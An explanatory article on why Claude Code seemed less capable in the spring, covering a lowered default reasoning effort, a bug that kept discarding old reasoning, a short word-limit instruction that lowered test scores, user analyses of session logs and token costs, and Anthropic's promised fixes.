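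Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could raise it, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, to save tokens. Instead, it removed it on every later turn. The model still had a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The bug also prevented Claude Code from reusing cached text, and Anthropic believes this used up customers' usage limits faster.

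The third change limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in its final response. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. When it later ran a broader set of tests, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both did 3% worse on one of them. Anthropic considered the drop serious enough to reverse the change immediately, but a test with 45 or even 445 tasks would probably have missed it, so the published comparisons can miss differences that matter in practice.

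Willison (2026) noted that the complaints were justified but the models were not to blame. One of the more thorough complaints came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm everything in her report, but it fits the symptoms she described.

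In the spring, some users blamed the model for faults in the harness. In January, a user with both a new model and a new version of Claude Code could just as easily have credited the harness for the model's work.

Costs may also have changed between versions. The blog Neoteric describes a user who sent the same request through four versions in April. Version 2.1.98 used 49,726 tokens of newly cached text and version 2.1.100 used 69,922, about 40% more. This is one person's measurement, so it doesn't show how many other users were affected.

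Anthropic's tests missed the spring problems partly because many employees used internal versions instead of the public one. The reasoning bug appeared only in old sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews. Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic later gave the model the faulty change and the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

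Anthropic promised that more employees would use the public version and that it would test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model. It also promised broader tests and a gradual release for any change that might make the agent less intelligent. These last two measures depend on someone recognising that a change carries this risk, and removing old reasoning had looked like a simple way to save tokens.
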